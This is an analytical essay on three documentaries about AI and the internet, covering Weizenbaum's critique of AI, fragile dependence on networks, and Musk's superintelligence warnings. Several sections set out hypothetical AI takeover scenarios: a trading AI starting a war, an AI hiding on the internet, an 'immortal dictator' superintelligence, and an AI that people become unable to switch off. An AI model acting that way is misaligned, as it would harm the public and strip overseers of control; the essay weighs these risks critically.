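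### Whether machines can understand

Weizenbaum developed his case in the book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the film he shortens it to a slogan, "Man is not computable". Cassady reports in *Plug and Pray*, a review for American librarians, that he delivers this line to an audience. The slogan covers three claims, about what machines can do, what people should let them do, and how people see themselves. These claims should be considered separately because very capable machines would weaken the first much more than the other two.

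John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", read the book as arguing that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He had written that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's, so its intelligence will always be alien to certain human affairs. He made the same point more simply two months before he died, when he said "She was never a child" of an artificial companion during a panel at Davos.

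In this form the claim still stands, because no AI model was ever a child, however capable the models have become. They can now discuss Shakespeare for hours, which Marvin Minsky, Weizenbaum's colleague at MIT, had predicted for 1980. But the difference matters less in practice than Weizenbaum supposed. A midwife who has never given birth can be excellent at her job, partly because she has listened to so many women who have. A language model has learned from more such accounts than anyone could read in a lifetime. It can't, however, offer the company of someone who has been through the same thing. If a widow wants to talk to somebody who has also lost a husband, a more eloquent machine would not help her.

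The argument doesn't fully support the slogan that people are not machines. An unusual upbringing is a good reason to expect a strange mind, but it doesn't show that no computation could do what a brain does. People's reactions to ELIZA don't show this either. They show that people are poor judges of understanding from a chat, which is a reason to distrust impressions of later programs but not evidence of what those programs understand.

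Kurzweil's picture of the brain deserves some suspicion too. In the film he treats it as a hard disk that loses data and ought to have a backup. Hutter cites two cultural historians, Christina von Braun and Inge Stephan, who observe that scholars have compared the brain to the electricity grid, then the telegraph network, then the computer and lately the internet, each time choosing the newest technology. The latest comparison could still be right, but people in 1880 were presumably just as confident in the telegraph comparison.

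### Tasks to keep from machines

Weizenbaum also held that people should not give certain tasks to computers, even if computers can do them. His main example was psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no reason to object if the treatment cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what the patient loses. He feared that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects.

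No advance in AI can refute a claim of this kind, because the claim already allows that a computer may be able to do the task. It still needs a reason for each task, though, and some of Weizenbaum's reasons would hold up better than others as AI improves. The book says that people do not *now* have any way of making computers wise and so should not *now* give them tasks that demand wisdom. That prohibition would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer. His fear about the patient's self-image would still apply, but it is a prediction about patients and could turn out to be false.

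The Weizenbaum-Institut booklet gives the usual defence of today's therapy apps, which is that appointments with human therapists are scarce and an app is better than nothing. This is a strong argument for someone facing a six-month wait. It is weaker as a basis for policy, because a health service that has a cheap app may stop paying for therapists, leaving patients with no alternative to the app.

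Weizenbaum's deeper complaint was about what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, the habit of asking only which means will reach a goal and never whether the goal is good. The University of St Andrews' lecture notes on his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarize a story he told about the Vietnam War. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but didn't think a moral objection was enough, so they offered the military a more effective alternative, which was to scatter landmines. A more capable machine would have found them a more efficient alternative, but they still would not have said that the bombing was wrong.

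### Seeing people as machines

Weizenbaum's third claim is that people who think of others as machines will treat them worse. Labocine's *Plug and Pray*, a catalogue entry for the film, presents this as central to his argument that the more responsibilities people hand to computers, the more they will come to see themselves as mere machines.

Weizenbaum, whose Jewish family fled Berlin in 1936 when he was 13, compared Minsky's phrase for the brain, a "meat machine", to the Nazis' portrayal of Jews as vermin. He said the Nazi metaphor had legitimized mass murder, and he thought Minsky's phrase also destroyed reverence for human beings and made the end of humanity seem bearable. In his reply to McCarthy, he gave the milder example of surgeons, who need some distance from the person they are cutting open. He said that after years of seeing patients as things to cut and sew, many surgeons see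 everyone that way, including themselves.

Comparing people to machines need not have the same effect as comparing them to vermin, because people repair machines and exterminate vermin. A depressed man may be relieved to hear that something in his brain has gone wrong and that he isn't lazy. The belief that people are machines could also have ugly consequences and still be true. Weizenbaum's colleagues once accused him of being a "carbon-based chauvinist". If a machine could one day suffer, a rule against comparing it with people would make its suffering easier to ignore.

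Even so, progress in AI strengthens this claim the most. The Weizenbaum-Institut booklet describes parcel couriers who have heard for years that robots and drones will replace them, and who work faster and faster to keep up with machines that haven't arrived. Competition between delivery firms must also contribute. Once a machine does the job better, an employer can measure how far each worker falls short of it. Weizenbaum wanted people's worth not to depend on that measurement, and his demand makes just as much sense if they fall far short.

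### What the roboticists reply

Kurzweil says in the film that people have always gone beyond their natural limits, and Hutter, who is no admirer, concedes this. Kurzweil adds with a smile that people update their software every few months but haven't been updated themselves for thousands of years. Someone who wears glasses or takes antibiotics can't object to a blood-cleaning nanobot merely because it is unnatural, but that doesn't mean every limit is worth crossing. Schanze told kinofenster that he found the aim of abolishing biological death very threatening.

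Hiroshi Ishiguro, who runs the Intelligent Robotics Laboratory at Osaka University, has built a robot double of himself and wants humanlike robots to help care for patients, old people and children. When Schanze asks him about the character of robots and their place in society, he answers that Japanese culture ascribes a soul even to stones. This is a reasonable reply to Weizenbaum, who assumed that comparing people to machines must degrade people. If everything already has a soul, the comparison can raise the status of machines without lowering that of people. But this belief also makes the ELIZA problem worse, because a patient who readily grants a soul to a carer robot may not notice that the robot doesn't care about him.

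Ishiguro then asks of people, "Who has a will?" If nobody has free will, robots can't be inferior for lacking it. The question also challenges the film's purpose, because Schanze hoped viewers would regain the freedom to say yes or no to a technology. Weizenbaum, in his book, told scientists to learn to say no. Both appeals require only that people can consider reasons and sometimes change what they do, not that their will is independent of the brain. But a sufficiently capable machine might also be able to consider reasons and change what it does.

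Giorgio Metta, in Genoa, works on iCub, a European project to build a child-sized robot that learns. His approach answers Weizenbaum's argument about upbringing most directly. If a machine's intelligence is alien because it never had a childhood, engineers can try to give it something like one, with a body and objects to handle. Metta is explaining this enthusiastically when the institute's computer crashes. Minoru Asada, another roboticist, describes people and robots as two "species" that might merge, but Weizenbaum had written in his book that "computers and men are not species of the same genus".

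Neither side foresaw that programs would become good at conversation by learning mainly from text, without a body or anything like a childhood. So a machine needs less human experience to talk like a person than Weizenbaum or Metta might have expected.

### Robots for war

Schanze's worries about military robots are more concrete. The prototype vehicles that comically got stuck in a cornfield were part of serious plans. Cassady describes heavy American and German military investment and a vision of widespread combat robots and drones by 2030. Schanze told kinofenster that, judging by what Pentagon representatives say, it is only a matter of time before machines make their own decisions in war.

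Weizenbaum had been close to military research for most of his career. The Pentagon's research agency paid for part of the work on ELIZA, as the first page of the 1966 paper acknowledges. In his book he described a project to make computers understand speech, whose chief sponsor saw it as a long step towards a fully automated battlefield. He also predicted that governments would use speech recognition to listen in on people. He came to believe that researchers must assume the military will use whatever they invent, which was one reason he turned away from the field.

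The 2030 date looks too late for drones. The Weizenbaum-Institut booklet reports autonomous drone attacks behind the lines in Ukraine and AI systems that helped the Israeli military select targets in Gaza, and by late 2026 AI-assisted targeting is an ordinary part of major wars. The date looks too early for robot soldiers, because humanoid combat robots are not yet common in those wars.

### Awards and reviews

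The film won the Bavarian Film Award for best documentary, the jury's grand prize at the Pariscience festival in Paris, and further prizes in La Coruña, Athens and Olomouc. Most of these came from festivals of science film, which is a little surprising for a film so hard on scientists. (Filmportal's entry for *Plug & Pray* gives a running time of 95 minutes where most sources give 91. The gap between cinema and video speeds accounts for the difference here.)

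Reviewers disagreed about how fair Schanze was. The German film rating board gave *Plug & Pray* its top grade and praised him for a many-sided picture that avoids the usual horror scenarios. Baute thought the editing sometimes reduced hard questions to a contest between naive believers in the future and one thoughtful old man. Baute's view is more convincing, because Weizenbaum is the only one of the eight participants listed by Filmportal who is accompanied by Bach's music and shown on a boat. Schanze says in the DVD's extra material that the working scientists all seemed absorbed in their work and never had time. They may come across as unreflective because their interviews were squeezed between meetings.

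Cassady recommended the film but compared Weizenbaum to a frail King Canute ordering back the sea. The comparison fits Weizenbaum's remarks about the limits of machines better than it fits his warnings about how people shouldn't use them. Frankfurt-Tipp's reviewer found *Plug & Pray* entertaining and worth seeing, though a bit dry in places.

Hutter makes the sharpest criticism. He values the film for its look into the researchers' minds, and notes that none of them is a woman. But he thinks Schanze lumps together military research, helpful machines, and the question of whether people should merge with robots. He argues that this makes the researchers look good, because each can give a sound answer to some part of the charge. Kurzweil's remark about natural limits is a good defence of an artificial hand but not of a robot that decides whom to shoot, and Schanze could have asked him about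 such robots separately.

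## Dependence on connected machines: Lo and Behold

Werner Herzog's *Lo and Behold* is about the internet and covers even more subjects than Schanze's film. Its ten chapters range from online harassment and gaming addiction to hacking and a colony on Mars. The title comes from the first message on the network that became the internet. On 29 October 1969, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) began typing "login" to a computer at the Stanford Research Institute, and the system crashed after "lo".

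Only one chapter is mainly about AI. Robots, self-driving cars and the question of whether the internet could have a mind come up in a few others. Chapters average just under ten minutes, so the AI and robot material probably fills between a fifth and a quarter of the film.

### Footballers, cars and a hedge fund

At Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the researcher Joydeep Biswas shows Herzog a team of football-playing robots. The squat, wheeled machines can move in any direction and kick a ball along the ground or into the air. Nobody steers them during a match. According to the blog post *Lo and Behold*, they all stand still for a moment after a goal before chasing the ball again. The A.V. Club's *Werner Herzog explores the future of sports* reports that the researchers expect robots to beat the human world champions by 2050.

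That target comes from RoboCup, an annual robot football competition whose organisers want humanoid robots to meet it under the official rules. Biswas's machines let researchers work on passing and teamwork without first having to make robots run on two legs.

Herzog asks a researcher whether he loves the team's star, Robot 8. "Yes, we do," he answers. "We do love Robot 8." In the league for these small robots, a computer beside the pitch follows the game through overhead cameras and decides what each robot on its team should do. Robot 8 may have better wheels than its teammates, but the same computer makes the decisions for all of them. The researchers' affection for it, like people's reactions to ELIZA, is evidence about how people respond to machines.

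Another roboticist in the film says it will be great when robots have anything like the intelligence of a cockroach. That remark was a better guide to the robots of 2016 than the trailer, which gives a different impression. Davis (2016), in *The Most Terrifying Quotes from Werner Herzog's New Documentary*, jokes that a robot "testing its limbs on its own" no longer needs people and will soon build itself some friends.

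In Motherboard's account, Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford roboticist who had led Google's work on self-driving cars, says that only the driver learns from a mistake that causes an accident. A self-driving car, he says, could share the lesson with every other car at once, and none of them would make that mistake again. Some cars might still repeat it, because a program that learns from examples can handle a situation correctly on one street and wrongly on the next. Errors can also spread through the same connection just as quickly. A bad software update can reach every car in the fleet and endanger many more people than one driver's bad habit. Cars that run the same software also tend to fail together. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stalled at junctions across the city.

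Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gives the film's clearest example of an AI doing harm. Suppose a hedge-fund manager tells an AI to maximise the value of a portfolio. The AI might bet against consumer companies, buy shares in arms manufacturers and start a war. *Werner Herzog’s Lo and Behold* (Motherboard and Reed, 2016) quotes him in slightly different words but gives the same steps. Musk worries here that an AI will carry out a careless instruction and do harm without wishing to. The last step is the hardest, because a trading program has no obvious way to start a war. A superintelligence might find one, and Musk makes that larger argument in Chris Paine's film.

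### Whether machines can love or dream

Herzog also asks questions that engineers seldom hear. The British Film Institute quotes him asking whether your dishwasher can fall in love with your refrigerator. His answer seems to be no. Cinesnark quotes him, without context, as saying "They cannot fall in love, as we can".

Near the end of the film, Herzog cites a remark he attributes to the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, that war sometimes dreams of itself, and asks several speakers whether the internet could start to do the same. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor, replies that it already has. Tim Berners-Lee thought of the World Wide Web, chose not to patent it, and let anyone build websites on top of the existing network. "The web is the internet dreaming of itself," Zittrain says. On this reading, the internet can dream of itself without having a mind, because people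 did all the dreaming.

Herzog meant the question more literally. In Popular Science's *Director Werner Herzog Talks About The Intersection of Humanity And Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he said he felt instinctively that the internet will become so complex that it might become self-reflective. A speaker in the trailer goes further, saying that AI may already have evolved on the internet, since it wouldn't necessarily reveal itself to us. No observation could count against this, because an AI that hides perfectly looks the same as no AI. Complexity is also a weak reason to expect self-reflection, since the weather is extremely complex and nobody expects it to start thinking.

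Much of the text that companies used to train the AI models of 2026 came from the web, though the models did not emerge from it by themselves. In *Werner Herzog Wants To Know*, Atkinson thought the question of when the internet's data might become an intelligence deserved more scrutiny, and that Herzog could have gone further with "a few A.I. classes under his belt".

### Hostile machines and fragile dependence

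Musk's hedge fund example and the hidden AI both express the fear of a hostile machine, one that acts against people. A machine could do this without hating anyone if it were good at pursuing a goal that conflicted with people's goals. Such a machine becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, and people would badly want to be able to switch it off.

Much of the rest of the film is about fragile dependence, in which a society can't function when its machines fail. Here the machines do what people want until they stop, and the danger is that nobody can switch them back on. Better machines can make this worse, because people throw away their paper maps once satellite navigation is good enough. Leonard Kleinrock, one of the engineers behind the 1969 message, tells Herzog that he had hoped the internet would become invisible, but people seldom keep a backup for something they have stopped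 noticing.

Herzog's chapter on solar flares shows this dependence most clearly. Lucianne Walkowicz, an astronomer at Chicago's Adler Planetarium, describes the Carrington Event, a solar storm that wrecked telegraph equipment in 1859. In such a storm, a cloud of magnetised gas from the sun reaches the Earth and disturbs its magnetic field. The changing field drives electric currents through long conductors, which in 1859 were telegraph wires. Today the important ones are high-voltage power lines, where the extra current can overheat transformers or trip the switches that protect them. Without electricity, mobile phone masts drain their batteries within hours, card payments and petrol pumps stop, and in many places the water pumps eventually stop too.

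A solar storm could set off this chain of events by overheating transformers, without any intelligent machine being involved. The Carrington Event of 1859 delayed some telegrams but barely affected most people's daily lives. The same storm would be more disruptive today because people rely on refrigerated warehouses for food and on a network to pay for it.

Lawrence Krauss, a cosmologist, says in the film that if a flare destroyed the world's "information fabric", modern civilisation would collapse and people would not remember how they used to live. Walkowicz, whom The Creators Project also quotes, is more careful, saying that even smaller flares disrupt communications and satellites and cause power cuts. Past storms support Walkowicz's statement. A storm in March 1989 cut off electricity to about six million people in Quebec, most of whom had it back within nine hours. In May 2024, the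 strongest storm in two decades disrupted satellite guidance on American farmers' tractors during planting, but the power grids held. A storm on the scale of 1859 would be stronger than either, and large transformers can take more than a year to replace, so a blackout lasting weeks or months in some regions is a reasonable fear. Krauss's claim goes much further, because the collapse of civilisation would require widespread damage that engineers could not work around.

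An ordinary mistake has since shown how fragile dependence on connected computers can be, and shown it better than any solar storm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its protective software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Most organisations recovered within days, which gives some reason to doubt predictions of collapse.

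Dependence and hostility are separate dangers, but dependence makes a hostile machine harder to deal with. If a country's hospitals and banks could not run without an AI system, its government would hesitate to switch the system off even after it began to misbehave. In 2001, Kurzweil called it an illusion that people could keep a hand on the plug. Dependence could make him right even if the machine did not resist.

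### NetScout's film

NetScout, the Massachusetts company that paid for *Lo and Behold*, sells tools for monitoring computer networks, so it had a commercial interest in people worrying about network failures. In 2015 its marketing chief, Jim McNiel, wanted to make the company better known, and the advertising agency Pereira & O'Dell proposed short commercial films by Herzog. McNiel described this in an *Adweek* article, which Mitnick Security republished as *An Unexpected Journey With Werner Herzog*.

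Herzog first replied, "No! I do not do commercials." McNiel reminded him of the films he had made for AT&T about texting while driving, but Herzog said the internet didn't interest him. McNiel then brought up a news story about a severed cable that had taken much of Arizona offline. Herzog said he had got by fine without the internet in the 1980s. McNiel answered that losing it now would send people back to the 1880s, and Herzog eventually agreed to the project.

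In a 2016 interview with the advertising magazine shots, Dave Arnold, the agency's creative director, attributed the remark about the 1880s to Herzog. In Arnold's version, people can't return to the 1980s after a solar flare because the analogue systems of that time no longer exist, so they have to catch food with their hands. This misrepresents the 1880s, which had farms and railways. Herzog was presumably repeating what McNiel had told him, in which case one of the film's main ideas about dependence came from the sponsor before shooting began.

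The shorts became a feature after Herzog filmed at Def Con, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. He wrote to McNiel that the project had "taken on its own life", and NetScout's chief executive, Anil Singhal, backed the longer film. Motherboard instead attributes the change to a visit to Ted Nelson, the computing pioneer who coined the word "hypertext". Redding and Hunt, in *The Two Werner Herzogs*, say that the agency had pitched a feature from the start. McNiel's account that the project began as shorts is more convincing, because he quotes Herzog's letter and UCLA Samueli's *Werner Herzog film follows internet from its birth at UCLA* also describes a series of YouTube shorts. However, the story of a film outgrowing its sponsor's plans is also good publicity, which is a reason for some caution.

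Accounts of how much control NetScout had are harder to reconcile. In an interview excerpted in Saville Productions' *Does The Internet Dream About Itself?*, Herzog said he was "completely left alone". Motherboard reports that he had final cut and that NetScout asked for one change, removing some of the vilest comments by internet trolls, which he thought sensible. But McNiel told Redding and Hunt that he came up with the ten chapters and the list of interviewees, although Herzog suggested names too. Even with final cut, Herzog could use only the interviews that had been arranged. McNiel also said he had to rein Herzog in when the film became too dark.

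*Screen Daily* noted that Herzog included the internet's worst tendencies despite NetScout's sponsorship. This is weaker evidence of his independence than it seems, since NetScout wanted the film to raise some of those fears. The agency's award entry on Love the Work (2017) says one aim was to tell a story about "how society crumbles without the connectivity of the internet". Its entry there the next year calls the film "An ad that viewers paid to watch". In the trailer, someone says that we must all become "the guardians of this fragile new world". NETSCOUT (2016) uses almost the same phrase, "Guardians of the Connected World", for the people who need its tools.

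Herzog's omissions may be more revealing. *Werner Herzog takes on the Internet* (Ivers, 2016) quotes A. O. Scott of *The New York Times*, who thought Herzog neglected connectivity as a tool of corporate and state power. Surveillance would have been an awkward subject for NetScout, an early developer of programs that record the data passing through a network. Reed suspects that some such topics were off limits, but also thinks Herzog had lacked a broad critical perspective for decades, with or without a sponsor. There is no direct evidence that NetScout forbade anything. The company more likely influenced the film through the choice of subject and speakers.

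### The reviews

Most critics liked the film, and Rotten Tomatoes counts 92% of 143 reviews as positive. Their usual complaint was that Herzog skims his subjects. The Verge's *Werner Herzog’s internet doc Lo and Behold is a must-see* (2016) remarked that the robot footballers disappear as quickly as they arrive and compared the film to a "hurried amusement park tour". Film Comment's *Film of the Week* was harsher and saw "a series of unconnected mini-essays or sketches". *Screen Daily* expected AI experts to be frustrated but defended the breadth as Herzog's aim.

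Gray, in *The Future More Vivid*, ranked *Lo and Behold* among Herzog's best recent documentaries and thought Herzog's sense of wonder held the chapters together. He found the film strangely inspiring even at its most alarming, whereas Reed thought it ended up treating technology as a threat to humanity's existence. Both reactions are understandable, because the film spends only ten minutes on each subject and gives viewers little help in comparing them. Someone who has just watched chapters on solar flares and AI can easily come away with one vague dread of technology, although the two dangers call for different precautions.

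Writing in *Vice*, Adam Nayman thought Herzog seemed to be stoking fears that our tools are evolving beyond our control, which he called a twist on the director's usual theme of nature's indifference. His reading fits Musk's hedge fund and the AI that hides on the internet, but not the solar flares, where the danger is still nature's indifference and the tools stop working.

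## Losing control to a superintelligence: Do You Trust This Computer?

In Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Elon Musk imagines a superintelligence that rules the world and never dies. In Herzog's film, he imagines a trading program that starts a war. Paine had made his name with *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006) and was usually hopeful about technology. In The Pitt News' *Q&A*, he says Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligence, which at first struck him as unlikely, got him interested in AI. In McMahon's *Interview with Writer/Director Chris Paine for 'Do You Trust this Computer'*, he says his team recorded hundreds of hours of interviews and took a year to cut them to less than 80 minutes.

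### From the operating theatre to superintelligence

Paine begins with uses of AI that most viewers would welcome. In the dialogue list published by The Film Collaborative, Eric Horvitz, director of a Microsoft research laboratory, says he has lost his mother and his brother's family to car accidents and that automation could almost eliminate such deaths. A doctor describes a program that instantly applies what it learned from a million mammograms to the next one. Stuart Russell then asks how a smarter machine could not be a better one, and says he came to find this view a bit naive.

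Paine next covers the collection of personal data, lost jobs, robotic surgery, software that reads emotions from faces, and drones that might choose their own targets. He turns to superintelligence about three-fifths of the way through. He then returns to the present, with a stock market crash and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and ends with Musk's warning about a dictator.

Several of the film's present-day examples involve little AI. A surgeon steers the da Vinci robot, and Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director, says in the film that surgical robots often don't have much intelligence. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford calls machines "natural psychopaths" and cites the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading wiped a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes, though most of it came back the same afternoon. But CleanTechnica's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2018) says the trading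 programs may only have been following simple if-then rules, and suggests "Artificial Stupidity" as a better name.

Cambridge Analytica claimed that it could sway voters with messages tailored to their Facebook data. Jonathan Nolan, the *Westworld* co-creator, links the company to Donald Trump's election and to Brexit "if we believe the hype". There was good reason to doubt the company's influence. Ted Cruz, the client its chief executive boasts about in the film, lost the Republican nomination, and in 2020 Britain's data regulator concluded that the company had played no part in the Brexit campaign beyond some initial enquiries.

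Michal Kosinski, who studies online behaviour at Stanford, says the AI behind Facebook's news feed had the task of keeping users engaged and succeeded, partly by showing them fake news that Facebook's own engineers disliked. Russell worries that a much more capable machine could do something similar, such as curing cancer in a way that conflicts with many other things people care about. Enrique Jacome, a surgeon, describes his dependence on a surgical robot. He uses it for nearly all of the roughly 150 hysterectomies he does each year, and says he no longer remembers how to open a patient.

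These cases make it more believable that people will give powerful systems badly chosen goals and then come to depend on those systems. However, Facebook's engineers could change the news feed whenever the company let them, and the feed did nothing to stop them. A viewer who accepts everything Paine shows about 2018 still needs a reason to think that machines will become far more capable than people and that people won't be able to correct them.

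Russell offers a story from physics for the first of these. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read about it the next morning, was annoyed, and soon worked out how a chain reaction could do it. The story is a good answer to anyone who is certain that superintelligence is centuries away, but Russell chose it because the breakthrough came quickly. Since the 1950s, physicists have also expected fusion power within a few decades, and power stations still don't run on it.

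The film review site Flick Filosopher complained that Paine seems to conflate an AI that surpasses people with the abuse of personal data. Paine was unsure which danger mattered most. In the *Director's Statement* on the film's website, he calls autonomous weapons the film's "biggest concern" but ends with Musk's comments on superintelligence.

The speakers' forecasts have had mixed results. Musk says, "We have five years." There was no superintelligence by 2023, but he may have meant the time left to prepare. David Ferrucci, who led the development of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, expected a computer that could learn to understand by itself within three to five years. ChatGPT came out within that period, in November 2022, but whether it fulfills his forecast depends on what "understand" means. The author James Barrat said that a robot called Baxter could do almost anything people do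 with their hands, but its manufacturer closed six months after the film's premiere. Barrat also said that America's four million professional drivers would soon be unemployed, but most of them still work as drivers.

### The immortal dictator

Musk's argument takes him about half a minute. It has four steps:

1. A superintelligence would give decisive power over everyone else.
2. A single company, group or machine could hold that power.
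3. Human tyrants die, but a superintelligence would not.
4. People could therefore lose their freedom permanently.

Musk starts by talking about a few people who own a superintelligence and ends by talking about the AI itself, so journalists understood him in different ways. In *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, Ducharme (2018) writes that whoever develops the superintelligence could become the immortal dictator. In Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*, the dictator is the machine. Which of them could rule depends on whether the AI obeys its owners.

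The film's best support for the claim about power is Russell's remark that people owe everything they have to intelligence, not to big teeth or claws. One objection is that very clever people seldom run countries. Mining ore and commanding troops take more than intelligence, and a brilliant plan can fail because other people won't cooperate. But a clever person is only one person, while a superintelligence could run as thousands of copies. It could also earn money online and pay people to do the physical work, so its lack of hands wouldn't hold it back for long.

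Opposition is a more serious obstacle. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. The example is only partly reassuring, because it had few bombs at first and its leaders did not try. It suggests that power depends on the size of the lead and on the goals of whoever is ahead. Sean Gourley, who runs the AI company Primer, says in the film that whoever has the best AI will probably dominate the planet. A slight advantage over rival AIs would hardly be enough for that.

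Whether anyone could get far enough ahead is therefore crucial, and the AI industry of late 2026 gives some reason for doubt. Several companies have models of similar ability, and the best downloadable Chinese models are only months behind. Musk's defenders can reply that recursive self-improvement would make a small lead matter much more. Suppose one company is six months ahead when its AI starts to speed up research tenfold. By the time a rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. But AI research also needs chips and long experiments, which may not speed up nearly as much, and rivals can steal the leader's programs or hire the people who wrote them.

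A dictator's death usually doesn't free people from the dictatorship, though Musk treats it as their way of escape. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and in 92% of cases the regime survived. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 despite two such deaths. Dictatorships more often end because soldiers refuse to shoot or officials change sides, and a ruler whose soldiers and officials were obedient machines would not face that risk. This is a stronger argument than the one about death, and it applies even to a mortal ruler, who could leave the machines to an heir.

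An AI that ruled by itself would not age, and it could keep backups. But it would still have to replace its chips, and it would presumably build better versions of itself. To remain the same dictator, it would need to pass on its goals intact each time. AI developers cannot yet reliably give the models they train the goals they intend. A superintelligence might well be better at this, but Musk assumes that it would succeed every time.

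History is a poor guide to whether a tyranny could be permanent. No human government has lasted forever, but empires fell to foreign rivals, rebellions and succession disputes, and a ruler with the only superintelligence might be able to prevent all of these. Musk shows that permanent tyranny is possible if several uncertain things happen together, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. Such a tyranny would be an existential risk, and even one that collapsed after 500 years would be reason enough to take precautions.

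Musk's precaution is to "democratize" AI so that no small group has all the power. This helps against a few people who control an obedient AI, but if the danger is that an AI will stop obeying, more developers mean more chances that one of them will lose control. Spreading the technology also makes it easier to misuse. Earlier in the film, Russell warns that with autonomous weapons it takes only one person and "a little program" to attack huge numbers of people. Paine never raises this with Musk. When Paine himself talks about democratizing AI, he means that everyone should have a say in where it is headed, which doesn't require giving everyone a copy.

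### DeepMind and Google's servers

Musk singles out DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google bought in 2014, which he says is "absolutely focused" on creating a superintelligence. He adds that DeepMind's AI has administrator-level access to Google's servers so that it can save energy. He warns that "a little software update" could let it take complete control of Google's systems and look at everyone's data.

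Google described the energy project four months after the premiere, in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018). By Google's account, the AI at first only made recommendations, which human operators checked and carried out. Later it controlled the cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings that would use the least energy while meeting a list of safety limits. A separate system in the building then checked the instructions against its own limits, and the operators could switch back to the older automatic controls at any time.

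So Musk seems to have been wrong about the access. Setting water temperatures doesn't require reading anyone's email. A malfunction could have overheated some servers, which would have been expensive for Google but wouldn't have given the program control of anything else. If an update had let it read private data, Google's engineers would have made that decision, and they already had access to the data without DeepMind's help. Gasparik and colleagues worked for Google and DeepMind and had good reason to stress safety, but Musk gives no evidence for his version. He also says that DeepMind's system could already beat all the original Atari games. In DeepMind's best-known Atari experiment, in 2015, the system came close to or exceeded a human tester's score on 29 of 49 games. DeepMind did not pass the human benchmark on all 57 games in its standard set until 2020.

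The underlying worry has held up better than the example. Eight years after the film, DeepMind, the company Musk singled out, was planning for misbehaviour by its own AI. Companies now give AI agents access to email, code and internal databases because agents can't do much work without it. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that some companies give an agent the same permissions as the employee it works for. John Flynn, DeepMind's head of security, warned that this arrangement can fail as automation spreads and it becomes unclear whom an agent is working for.

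Paine should also have told viewers that Musk was DeepMind's competitor. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to DeepMind. Court exhibits described in *Google’s AI architect lived rent free in Elon Musk’s head*, a Verge report republished by AIChief, include messages in which Zilis urged Musk to slow down Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Musk later wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to counter DeepMind and would try to do it through Tesla. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher, called most of what Musk and OpenAI's leaders had written about the laboratory "absolute rubbish" in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). The rivalry doesn't make Musk's fear insincere, since he might have founded a competitor because he was afraid.

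### Merging as a way out

Near the end of the film, several speakers suggest that people should join with AI instead of competing with it. Ray Kurzweil repeats his hope of merging with AI. Zilis observes that people take in a lot of information through their eyes but put it out very slowly, by talking or typing. Musk concludes that people will have to "either merge with AI or be left behind" and that AI must be "Us", not "the Other".

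Musk had founded Neuralink to make the brain implants this would require, and Zilis worked there too. Nobody mentions Neuralink in this part of the film. Tim Urban, another of Paine's speakers, had already explained Musk's plan at length in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, on his website Wait But Why.

Under Musk's proposal, even a person with a perfect connection to a superintelligence might be able to follow what it was doing for a while but have nothing to contribute. In chess, a player working with a program could beat the program alone in the mid-2000s, but today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing and may make the play worse. Musk could answer that the person's job is to choose the goals and leave the AI to work out how to achieve them. That would be valuable, but only if the AI accepts its goals from the person, and such an AI would be much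 less dangerous even without an implant.

An implant could also make matters worse. If the AI did not share its user's goals, a direct link to the brain would give it a new way to influence the user. And if merging with AI let people live indefinitely, as Kurzweil hopes, a human tyrant could merge and become the immortal dictator himself.

Nolan saw some of this risk. On stage with Musk at the South by Southwest festival in March 2018, he said, "I'm keeping my brain air-gapped," according to GeekWire. An air-gapped computer is not connected to any network, so nobody can hack it from a distance. Paine leaves this remark out of the film, in which Nolan calls people "the last analog object in a digital universe" and complains about their limited input and output. The editing makes him sound like a supporter of the plan he had publicly declined to join.

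Musk's timetable was too optimistic as well. Fortune's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2017) reported that he wanted a product on the market in about four years. *The first person to get a Neuralink chip in his brain* (Smith, 2025) describes Noland Arbaugh as the first human recipient. He had his operation in January 2024 as part of a trial. Arbaugh is paralysed, and the implant lets him control a computer by thought, which benefits him greatly but doesn't make him smarter.

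### Calmer voices

According to GeekWire, Horvitz and Ferrucci seemed less afraid of a machine takeover than the other speakers. Ferrucci talks mainly about what AI can do, such as spotting early signs of disease. He also says that much language AI has no logical model of the world and relies only on which words appear near each other. People's reactions to ELIZA show why this caution was useful, though today's models do far more with the same kind of learning than most people expected in 2018.

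Horvitz disagrees with Musk less than his calm tone suggests. He compares AI in 2018 with the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, about 65 years before the jumbo jet. He says that in another 65 years or so there will be machines "beyond human control". He then asks whether people should worry and answers, "I'm not sure it's going to help." But worry can help if it leads people to act, and 65 years would give them plenty of time.

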